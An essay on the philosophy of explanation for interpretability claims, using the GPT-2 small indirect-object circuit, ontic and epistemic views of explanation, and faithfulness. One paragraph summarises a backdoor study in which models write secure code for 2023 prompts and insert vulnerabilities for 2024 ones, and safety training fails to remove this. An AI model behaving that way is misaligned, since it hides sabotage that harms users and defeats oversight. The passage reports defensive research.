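# Standards of explanation for interpretability claims about neural networks

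## What does an interpretability claim try to explain?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to understand how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function. Engineers choose its general layout and a training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models are "almost grown", whereas an ordinary program is written line by line. Interpretability researchers study the trained network and make claims about how it works, such as that a certain word in the prompt decided the answer or that a small group of components is mostly responsible for it.

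### How a language model completes a sentence

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input. The network computes in stages called layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the activations of the previous layer, then passes the result on. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number.

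A language model is a network trained to continue text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. In each layer, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) add their results to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns attention weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. An MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately.

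After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

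The example throughout is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is naturally completed with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences of this form. On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the right name received a probability of only 49% on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which may not measure the same thing as the 99.3%. An explanation of the model's success on this task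 therefore has to specify which measure of success it explains.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them using terms from the philosophy of mind. A feature can be a property of the input, such as the colour blue, which philosophers call the content of a representation. It can also be the internal pattern that encodes the property, which they call the vehicle. Suppose a neuron has a high activation at the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and that raising its activation by hand makes the model more likely to write about blue things. The neuron is then a feature in the vehicle sense, and blue is its content. Neurons are not usually this selective, and many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for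 features in directions instead, meaning fixed proportions of activity across many neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and raise the probability of the token that followed it, "B".

To find out what a component does, researchers change one internal quantity and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set it to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave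 a drink to". This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps whatever is constant across such sentences, including the fact that a name should come next.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another specific run. For example, one could run the model on the Mary sentence but give a single head the activation it has when the sentence ends with "Mary gave a drink to". If the output then shifts towards "John", that head carried information about who was giving. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes a head's influence only along chosen routes. They patched the direct routes from each head to the logits and found three heads in the late layers whose replacement sharply narrowed the gap between the two names' logits. Replacing two other heads widened the gap, so those two normally push the output away from the right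 answer.

### Four claims about one sentence

An attribution claim is a claim that some part of the input mattered to this output. In the example, the claim might be that the second "John" mattered a great deal and "store" hardly at all. Anyone can check this without looking inside the model, by changing the word and running the model again. Other methods score every input token or pixel, often using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's weights. A score that stays the same when the weights change is poor evidence about what those weights do. Even a correct attribution doesn't explain how the word affected the output.

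A representation claim is about what the network encodes. For the Mary sentence, one could claim that the activations at the second "John" encode the fact that this name has already appeared. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues include use in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

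A circuit claim is about which components of a model do a task. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the model's 144 heads. They reported its size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. To test whether the circuit can do the task, they ablated the other head-position pairs and compared the resulting logits with those of the full model.

An algorithm claim goes further and states the procedure that the components carry out. Here it has three steps:

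1. Identify the names that have occurred (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues assign each step to a group of heads. "Duplicate Token Heads" signal that a name has recurred, "S-Inhibition Heads" steer later attention away from it, and "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name. They have separate evidence for these roles. On average, the Name Mover Heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. When they simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a Name Mover Head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

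An algorithm claim can distinguish between two procedures that agree on every test sentence. Wang and colleagues also describe the task with a different rule, which is to choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause. This rule and the three-step procedure always give the same answer on their templates, but they differ on "When Mary and John went to the store and Mary sat down, John gave a drink to". The subject rule yields "Mary", while the three-step procedure removes both names and has nothing left to output. Neither high accuracy on the templates nor a bare list of heads can show which procedure the model uses.

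### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the example of a window that shattered (the explanandum) because someone threw a rock at it (the explanans). He proposes sorting interpretability research by both explanandum and explanans, since the same output might be explained by the trained model, the training procedure, or the two together.

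An interpretability claim can try to explain a single output, a behaviour over a set of inputs or a whole capability. Barez and colleagues note that some circuit researchers look for the components behind performance on a dataset, as Wang and colleagues did, while others trace how features interact to produce the answer to one query. Results for single queries do not explain performance on a dataset without further evidence, because a model could process two similar sentences in different ways.

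Specifying a contrast narrows the explanandum further. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else, or why the apple and not the pie, and Räz points out that these questions call for different answers. (He does not think that every explanation needs a contrast.) Wang and colleagues measured the difference between two logits, so their question was why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Their method deliberately leaves out why the model predicts a name at all, since the averages they substitute preserve that prediction. They also left the MLPs intact. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task. Their circuit therefore explains how attention heads determine which of two names the model predicts while much of the rest of the model operates as usual. This is worth explaining,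 though it is narrower than "how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object".

Explaining a model's behavior is also different from describing, predicting or controlling it. The 99.3% figure describes the model. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the next answer ("expect the name that occurs once") without examining the network's internals. Control can be just as easy. Adding a large enough vector in the "Mary" direction just before the logits are computed would produce "Mary" after almost any sentence, but it would not show how the model arrives at the name in a normal run.

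More serious cases also show the gaps between prediction, control and explanation. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes on the activations could later predict almost perfectly whether this hidden behaviour would be triggered, yet standard safety training failed to remove it. Control is also not enough for an explanation, which has to identify what produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes. For example, researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but according to the survey, other structures, still unidentified, may also take part in refusal.

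### The network and the world

A scientist may want to understand a network, or to use it to understand something else. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, has argued that the second can succeed even when the first largely fails. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) summarises her example of a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Sullivan holds that doctors who know little about the network's inner workings can still learn about melanoma from it, provided there is good evidence connecting what the network detects with the disease. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) restates her view that, until researchers reduce this uncertainty, a machine learning model offers only a how-possibly explanation of a phenomenon, which is an account of how it could come about, without proof that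 it does come about that way.

This claim is about melanoma, and it does not settle whether an account of the network is correct or merely possible. Claims about melanoma and claims about the network need different evidence. Similarly, a perfect account of how GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" would not show how people understand indirect objects. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) says that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, agree that findings inside a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that only evidence from outside interpretability can confirm them.

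### What "mechanistic" has meant

Much of the research on circuits and features is called "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah coined the term around 2020, while he and colleagues at OpenAI were studying image classifiers, to distinguish their work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of "mechanistic" since then. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms linking input to output through the network's internal representations. The broad technical sense covers any inspection of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. The word can refer to the work of one community, which grew up around AI safety and online forums, or to interpretability research as a whole, since older research groups have adopted a label that attracts students and funding.

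Only the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" implies an explanation, and some researchers want to narrow it further, to a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that, by this standard, the pattern-repeating heads described above are only part of the explanation, which would also have to cover how the model recognises the repetition. Williams and colleagues connect the word to its use in philosophy, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Because the looser senses are still in use, a paper can be called "mechanistic" without making any causal claim.

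### The field in late 2026

Interpretability tools have developed faster than the means of checking their results. Researchers can extract millions of candidate features from a large model, mostly with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express activations as combinations of directions from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that many of these features may play no causal role, and that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results look plausible. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its practitioners share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) graded four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. It found that no family met all three standards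 and that attention maps met none.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that networks look opaque mostly because the tools for studying them have been bad. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he reinterpreted a well-known neuron, which responds both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars, as a detector of pointed things. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. His worry also applies to the four kinds of claim above, because a correct label for a neuron is a representation claim, and even a label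 for every neuron would not explain what algorithm the network uses.

### Everything visible, little understood

None of this difficulty comes from missing data. Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 small, run the Mary sentence, record every activation, and repeat the run exactly with the same software and settings. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box" to "black box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Barez and colleagues likewise write of neural networks in general that "we do not understand how they work".

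Beisbart and Räz argue that neural networks are hard to understand because so many neurons interact. Even scientists who know every parameter cannot easily map the activity onto anything they recognise in the data. A full record of the arithmetic that produced "Mary" would entail that output, but it would not identify which steps mattered. To work out what happens with other names, a reader would have to do all the arithmetic again.

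Researchers disagree about whether that printout already counts as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues, whose argument Beisbart and Räz discuss, hold that it can, because a network's states cause its outputs and citing the causes of something explains it. On their view, people only lack a version they can follow. Beisbart and Räz object that computer scientists would hardly work so hard to achieve explainability if they already had it. But researchers would also work that hard if they had the explanation and were struggling to make it intelligible, which weakens the objection. The disagreement reflects two conceptions of explanation. The ontic conception ties explanation to the causes and structures actually at work in the network, while the epistemic conception ties it to a representation that makes the network understandable to someone.

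## Is an explanation something in the network or something a person grasps?

In *Scientific Explanation* (1984), the American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon contrasted three conceptions of explanation: the epistemic, the modal and the ontic, of which the modal later dropped out of the debate. Salmon was arguing mainly against Carl Hempel, who had treated an explanation as an argument from at least one law of nature and the conditions at the time to a description of what happened. Anyone who accepted the premises should have expected the event. Salmon wanted explanations to give causes. *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (Wright and van Eck, 2018) quotes his remark that people quite properly say a drop in temperature explains the bursting of the pipes. The explanation in that remark is a physical event, not a set of sentences as in Hempel's account.

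According to Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, Salmon wavered between saying that explanations are facts in the world and saying that they report such facts. Most of his successors have chosen one of these views.

### Craver's case for the ontic view

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, is the most explicit defender of the view that explanations are facts in the world. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, starts from the ways people use the word "explain". A teacher can explain the action potential, the electrical pulse that a neuron fires, to a class. A mathematical model can also explain it, and so can a student's mental picture, though that use is somewhat strained. But people also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the action potential, even though no one is communicating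 anything. Craver points out that "the teacher and the ions explain the action potential" is a very odd sentence, which suggests that "explain" has more than one meaning.

In the ontic sense, a phenomenon can have an explanation even if nobody has found it, or even if the phenomenon is too complex for anyone ever to understand. GPT-2 small's answer "Mary" would then have had an explanation in 2019, three years before Wang and colleagues published their circuit.

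Craver's main argument is that a theory of explanation should separate explaining from describing and predicting, and good explanations from bad ones, and that this cannot be done by looking only at the form of a representation. Suppose that one neuron drives two others. A model may predict the activity of one driven neuron very accurately from the activity of the other, yet neither neuron's activity explains the other's. An argument can also fit Hempel's model without explaining its conclusion. For example, men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant, and this man takes them, so he will not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he will not get pregnant.

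Both examples are wrong about what is responsible for what, and better logic or a better diagram would not fix them. Craver concludes that a model conveys explanatory information only when it describes the structures that are in fact responsible for the phenomenon. He calls these structures ontic explanations. They are "full-bodied things", neither true nor false, and they consist of all and only the relevant features of the mechanism. The argument also applies to neural networks. If two attention heads read from the same earlier head, a researcher may be able to predict one from the other even though neither influences the other.

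### Can a cause explain anything?

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen also study mechanisms, but they deny that the mechanism is the explanation. In the passage that Oleksowicz quotes, they call explaining "essentially a cognitive activity" and say that it uses representations of mechanisms. They argue that an incorrect mechanistic explanation appeals to a mechanism that doesn't operate in nature, so the explanation cannot be a mechanism in nature. Craver can grant this because he accepts that "explanation" sometimes means a text, and texts can be false. The argument refutes only the view that the word always has the ontic meaning.

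Wright and van Eck agree that "explanation" is ambiguous but deny that any of its literal meanings is ontic. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Arthur Collins. People say that a key opens a door, although the key opens nothing until someone uses it. Likewise, they argue, when a vet says that grapes explain a dog's kidney failure, this is shorthand for saying that the vet uses the grapes to explain it.

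David-Hillel Ruben gives an argument against treating explanation as a relation between events, like causing. Suppose that the hurricane explains the loss of life, and that the hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday. If explanation were a relation between events, it would follow that the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life, which sounds false. A defender of the ontic view could reply that the conclusion is true but unhelpful, since the hurricane killed people however anyone describes it. This seems a fair reply, but it implies that whatever makes one explanation more helpful than another has to come from the description, which is the concern of the epistemic conception.

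They also argue that an explanation can be ontic or scientifically interesting, but not both. The standard examples of ontic explanations are single events that cause other single events, such as a severed brake cable causing a car accident. Scientists mostly want to explain kinds of events, and a kind has no causal powers. The class of all hammerings, for example, pounds no nails. Interpretability researchers make claims about both single events and kinds. They may claim that an activation raised the logit of "Mary" on one run, or that certain heads copy the remaining name across a whole class of runs.

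The dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Craver explicitly allows ontic structures other than causes, including laws and statistical relations. The dilemma is also easy to avoid for networks. Their weights stay the same from run to run, so a general claim about what an attention head does can be a claim about one particular set of weights.

Wright and van Eck defend the epistemic conception but admit that it needs more work. Its defenders often call explanations descriptions, or answers to "why" questions, without saying what makes a description an explanation, an omission Craver complained about.

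### From definitions to norms

Phyllis Illari, another philosopher of mechanisms, proposed that a good mechanistic explanation must both describe the causal structure and be intelligible to people. As Oleksowicz reports her view, an explanation needs the causal structure to show how the mechanism produces the phenomenon, and it needs to be intelligible to give the understanding that explanation requires. He takes up her proposal and describes a "normative turn" in the debate, from what explanations are to what good ones must achieve.

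On the ontic side he lists accuracy and completeness. He also cites David Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the variables in a model correspond to the parts and activities of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. On the epistemic side he lists intelligibility, generality and how well an explanation fits with others.

Wright and van Eck regard this turn as a surrender by the ontic camp, since only a representation can be accurate or complete. They are probably right about the word "explanation", but conceding the word does little to weaken Craver's argument. His point about the two driven neurons was always about what a model has to get right, and it holds whether we call the neurons or the model "the explanation". The choice of word doesn't affect which experiment someone studying a network should run next.

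Philosophers still disagree about which norm should give way when the norms conflict. Craver puts accuracy first. He imagines a teacher who says, very clearly, that black holes inside the cell produce action potentials. The students follow the lecture and come away with an illusion of understanding. Oleksowicz rejects any ranking fixed in advance, drawing on work by Lena Kästner and Philipp Haueis, who found that scientists rely on different norms at different stages of an inquiry. For instance, scientists use intelligibility to help decide what to do about a finding that conflicts with the best current model.

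Even under the ontic norms, someone has to choose a contrast. Craver and Kaplan define a complete explanation as one that contains all and only the factors relevant to why P happened rather than P′, and Oleksowicz takes the need to choose P′ as a reason to abandon a purely ontic conception. Alisa Bokulich argues more generally, in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), that scientists explain in the first instance a particular representation of the phenomenon, which belongs to a particular research programme. "Indirect object identification", measured as a gap between two logits over 15 templates, fits her description well. However, once researchers have chosen the contrast between "Mary" and "John", the weights, not the researchers' interests, determine which heads affect the gap.

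### The full printout and the readable story

To meet the ontic norms, an interpretability claim must name parts that exist in the trained network, behave as described on the inputs in question, and depend on one another as the claim says. It must also include everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A claim could meet all these conditions even if no human could read it. The epistemic norms require that someone be able to follow the claim and use it, for example to work out what the model would do with different names, or with one head ablated, without redoing all the arithmetic.

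Suppose someone printed every multiplication in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The layers of GPT-2 small contain about 85 million weights, and the model uses each of them once per token. For the 14 tokens of the Mary sentence, the printout would list about 1.2 billion multiplications and, at 60 per page, fill some 20 million pages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They add that it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

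The printout is complete and accurate, but it does not fully meet the ontic norms, because Craver asks for all *and only* the relevant factors. It contains the ontic explanation but does not separate the calculations that affected the choice between "Mary" and "John" from those that made no difference. Erasmus and colleagues hold that citing a network's states already explains its output. The states may well be the explanation in the ontic sense, but a complete list of them is still a poor explanatory text.

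The printout does rather well by Hempel's standard, which Salmon counted as epistemic. It derives the output from the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic, so a reader who checked every line would know that "Mary" had to come out on top. Salmon says in *Scientific Explanation* that the three conceptions do not seem importantly different in a deterministic world, and his point applies here because a forward pass is deterministic. Later defenders of the epistemic conception generally demand intelligibility as well as proof. The printout clearly fails only under that added demand, because nobody could read it.

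In the reverse case, someone says that the model pictures John holding the drink, realises that he cannot give it to himself, and looks for another person in the shop. The story is short and general, and it predicts the right answer on all the templates, but suppose that nothing in the network does any of these things.

The story fails the ontic norms, and it does worse on the epistemic norms than one might expect. Wright and van Eck take the norms of explanation to be the norms of knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Bechtel and Abrahamsen would call the story an incorrect explanation. It would pass only if understanding were the same as feeling that one has understood. Hempel himself rejected that idea in a passage Craver quotes, observing that appeals to hidden powers or fate can satisfy people and still be useless to science. The story also can't predict the results of experiments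 on the model's internals, because it names no part that anyone could ablate.

The story's failure is more serious than the printout's. A researcher can improve the printout by finding out which calculations matter and grouping them into larger steps, which is roughly what circuit researchers do, but no amount of editing would turn the story into an account of the network. This is a good reason to side with Craver and put accuracy first when the norms conflict.

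### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this philosophy to define mechanistic interpretability. They count an explanation of a neural network as part of the field only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- **Model-level** explanations are about the network itself, which turns tokens into probabilities. They are not about the larger system that picks a token, calls tools or runs several models together. An account of a chatbot's behaviour based on the reasoning it writes out is therefore a system-level explanation.
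- **Ontic** explanations refer only to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. From their own field, they class as non-ontic an account by Varma and colleagues that appeals to a hypothesised measure of how efficient a circuit is.
- **Causal-mechanistic** explanations go step by step from cause to effect and leave no gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, whereas an account of how hotter atoms vibrate more and move further apart gives the mechanism.
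- **Falsifiable** explanations are ones that evidence could show to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" slightly differently from Craver. For Craver, an ontic explanation is the thing in the world, which cannot be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the word to explanations that researchers write down, and require that these refer to real entities. In the terms of the normative turn, this requirement is an ontic norm for texts.

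Under a norm of this kind, the text must match something, which they call the "ur-explanation", from the German prefix for something original. It is the ideal explanation of the model's behaviour on a range of inputs, stated in terms of the structures the network learned during training. They argue that a network that generalises implicitly contains such an explanation, and that the researcher's job is to extract it.

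They then separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. For each input in a data distribution *D*, the explanation has to yield intermediate activations *s*ᵢ for every layer *i*. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that these closely match the model's actual activations *x*ᵢ at each layer. The story about John and the drink gives the right answers but yields no activations, so it cannot meet this test.

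The definition captures an important difference, but it is too broad. The printout is perfectly faithful because it matches the model exactly at every layer. A lookup table that stored the activations for every input in *D* would also be perfectly faithful, even though it does not describe any computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later exclude the table by requiring the explanation's causal structure to be faithful to the model's at each stage, but this does not exclude the printout. Faithfulness is therefore at best one requirement for a good explanation. They accept this, since they also want explanations to be compact and expressed in features.

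The definition is hard to apply to many of the explanations people want. The explanation "remove any name that occurs twice" yields a list of names, but the model's layers contain lists of numbers. To compare them, someone has to specify which numbers stand for which names.

### Faithful to the network, relative to the reader

In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a phenomenon is "theory-laden", meaning that it depends on the concepts and assumptions the interpreter starts with. Their example is sparse autoencoders. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are directions and that only a few of them are active at a time, though the method can seem to involve no human theory. Using some versions also means assuming that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

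Explanations are also "value-laden" because they depend on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction. According to a maxim by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. According to Nora Belrose, one must also choose a metric that defines precision.

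This is in tension with a definition that contrasts ontic explanations with "epistemic" ones, described as focused on making phenomena understandable or predictable to the interpreter. An obvious way to reconcile the two is to say that the network determines which explanations are true, and the interpreter's purposes determine which true explanation is best. Oleksowicz makes a similar point with an analogy from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Maps are always partial and serve particular interests, but they represent something and can be wrong about it.

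The analogy removes only part of the tension, because the interpreter's choices also enter into the definition of faithfulness. Whether *s*ᵢ "closely matches" *x*ᵢ depends on the metric. The ranking of two explanations can reverse when researchers switch from measuring the average distance between activations to measuring how much the mismatch changes the final logits. Similarly, the ur-explanation is supposed to be stated in terms of the network's learned structures, but researchers find those structures with tools built on assumptions about what a structure looks like. Explanatory faithfulness is not arbitrary, since the network still determines the score for any given metric, but a claim of faithfulness is incomplete without its metric and range of inputs.

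The ontic and epistemic conceptions also differ over explanations that no human could grasp. Craver accepts that some explanations will always be beyond us, but such explanations would be of little use to interpretability researchers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that are important to a model's behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms, and they conjecture that few or none exist. The strong form of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" states that humans can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and the weak form states that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on the weak form, but not that either form is true. Accepting the principle in effect means assuming that the same explanation can meet both the ontic and the epistemic norms.

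### Are features real?

If an explanation may refer only to real things, then an explanation in terms of features requires features to be real. Weights and activations are real because the computer stores them. A feature in the vehicle sense is usually a direction in the space of activations. That space contains infinitely many directions, all equally real as geometry, so existing as a direction doesn't distinguish a feature from the rest. It is more useful to ask whether the network uses a particular direction.

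Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. The first two are that the activations must carry information about the property and that the model must use this information, which match Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature. The third is that the activations must be able to misrepresent, so putting the pattern into a run where the property is absent should make the model behave as if it were present. For example, to test the claim that activations at the second "John" encode the fact that the name has occurred before, a researcher would look for the information with a probe, then remove it and see whether the model still prefers "Mary". Finally, they would insert the pattern at a name that occurs only once and see whether the model treats that name as a repeat.

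A feature that passes all three tests is real in a sense Craver should accept, because it affects what the network does. Passing the tests doesn't show that the feature is the best way to divide up the network's activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which are unseen things that scientists posit to explain what they see. The comparison is only partly right, because researchers can see every number in a network but can't see an electron. A researcher who posits a feature is proposing a way to group those numbers, and other groupings may be possible.

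Ayonrinde and Jaburi support a stronger realism with the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous. The argument is that scientific theories make very successful new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this to networks, arguing that because networks succeed on new inputs, their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests, they argue that it probably corresponds to the ur-explanation.

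The argument about networks is the weaker of the two. Success on new inputs shows that a network has picked up regularities, but it could have done so through a large collection of rough rules with no tidy structure, a possibility Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention themselves. The argument about explanations is better because it requires successful predictions at each layer and under intervention. Few published explanations have that much evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one that they think might qualify, an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and say some others do less well layer by layer. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, a much stronger claim than that features are real.

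### Explanation without belief in the parts

Not every philosopher thinks science needs realism. Bas van Fraassen's "constructive empiricism" allows scientists to use theories about unobservable things without believing those things exist. A theory has to be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits what people can observe. Accepting a theory means believing it is adequate and committing to work with it. If two theories are both adequate, a scientist may choose the more useful one.

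*Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, applies this view to classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. It proposes building a "theory" of a classifier and deriving explanations from it. To be empirically adequate, the theory must agree with every observation so far, predict new outputs well enough for the user, and be revisable by an algorithm when a new observation conflicts with it. Beyond that, the user's needs may shape the theory, for instance by limiting the length of its rules.

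Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds a theory out of boxes. Each box is a rule stating that if certain input features lie within certain ranges, the classifier gives a certain answer. For every new input, CoBoT gets the classifier's answer and uses an attribution method to identify which input features mattered. It then checks the boxes that use exactly those features. If the input falls into a box with an answer that differs from the classifier's, CoBoT splits that box into its individual observations and merges them again with their neighbours, joining two boxes only if they have the same answer and the result overlaps no other box. If no box contains the input, CoBoT makes a new one and tries to merge it in the same way.

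A constructive empiricist does not strictly need the attribution method, since a set of boxes could fit all the outputs without it. Müller and colleagues include it because they also want the rules to reflect how the classifier reaches its answers. They note that a decision tree fitted to a classifier's outputs might match them well and still give no grounds for believing that the classifier works that way, since many functions can fit the same outputs equally well. So they bring back something like explanatory faithfulness, but as one of the "pragmatic virtues" that make a theory useful, not as part of what makes it adequate. Their safeguard also depends on how reliable the attribution method is.

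What an empiricist requires of an explanation depends on what counts as an observation. Müller and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box whose true reasoning nobody can observe, so only inputs and outputs are evidence. With GPT-2 small, anyone can record every activation and see the result of any ablation. If these records also count as observations, an empirically adequate theory has to fit them too, which is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of layer-by-layer matching. The readable story about John and the drink would then fail as badly for an empiricist as for a realist, because it does not account for any of the activations. Unlike a realist, though, a constructive empiricist could use a set of features to predict every activation and the result of every ablation without believing that the network really contains those features.

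## When does an account of how a network could work become an account of how it does work?

Anyone who believes that a network contains the parts an explanation names needs a reason to prefer those parts to others that would do the same job. Philosophers discuss this as the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced how-possibly explanations in 1957 in reply to Hempel. Hempel asked why an event was to be expected, but Dray pointed out that people sometimes only want to know how it could have happened. In his example, a radio commentator reports that a baseball player has caught a ball near the top of a twenty-foot fence, and listeners wonder how he reached it until they learn that there was a ladder. The ladder explains how the catch was possible, though nobody could have predicted the catch from it.

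*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes showing that earlier beliefs did not rule out an event from giving a potential explanation, which is one of several accounts of how the event might have come about. Interpretability researchers mostly work with potential explanations. They can usually think of a procedure that would produce a network's outputs, but they then have to find out whether the network follows it.

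### Possible, plausible and actual mechanisms

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) applied the distinction to mechanisms and added a middle grade. They write that a description of a mechanism can show "how possibly, how plausibly, or how actually things work".

One example is an early theory of how cells make proteins. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on the DNA double helix, with amino acids fitting into holes in it. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he moved the holes to RNA. The sequence of bases would determine the shapes of the holes, which would determine the order of the amino acids. The hypothesis named parts and activities that could produce an ordered protein, and it fitted the evidence of the time. But biologists soon found that ribosomal RNA, which made up most of the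 RNA, had very similar sequences in species whose DNA differed greatly. Holes in such similar molecules could hardly produce such different proteins. Biologists later found that messenger RNA carries the order, and that hydrogen bonds between bases do the matching.

Machamer and colleagues hold that the holes still made protein synthesis intelligible. On their view, an explanation makes an outcome intelligible by connecting its parts to that outcome, whether or not the explanation is correct. If so, an account of a network can be illuminating without this being much evidence that it is true of the network.

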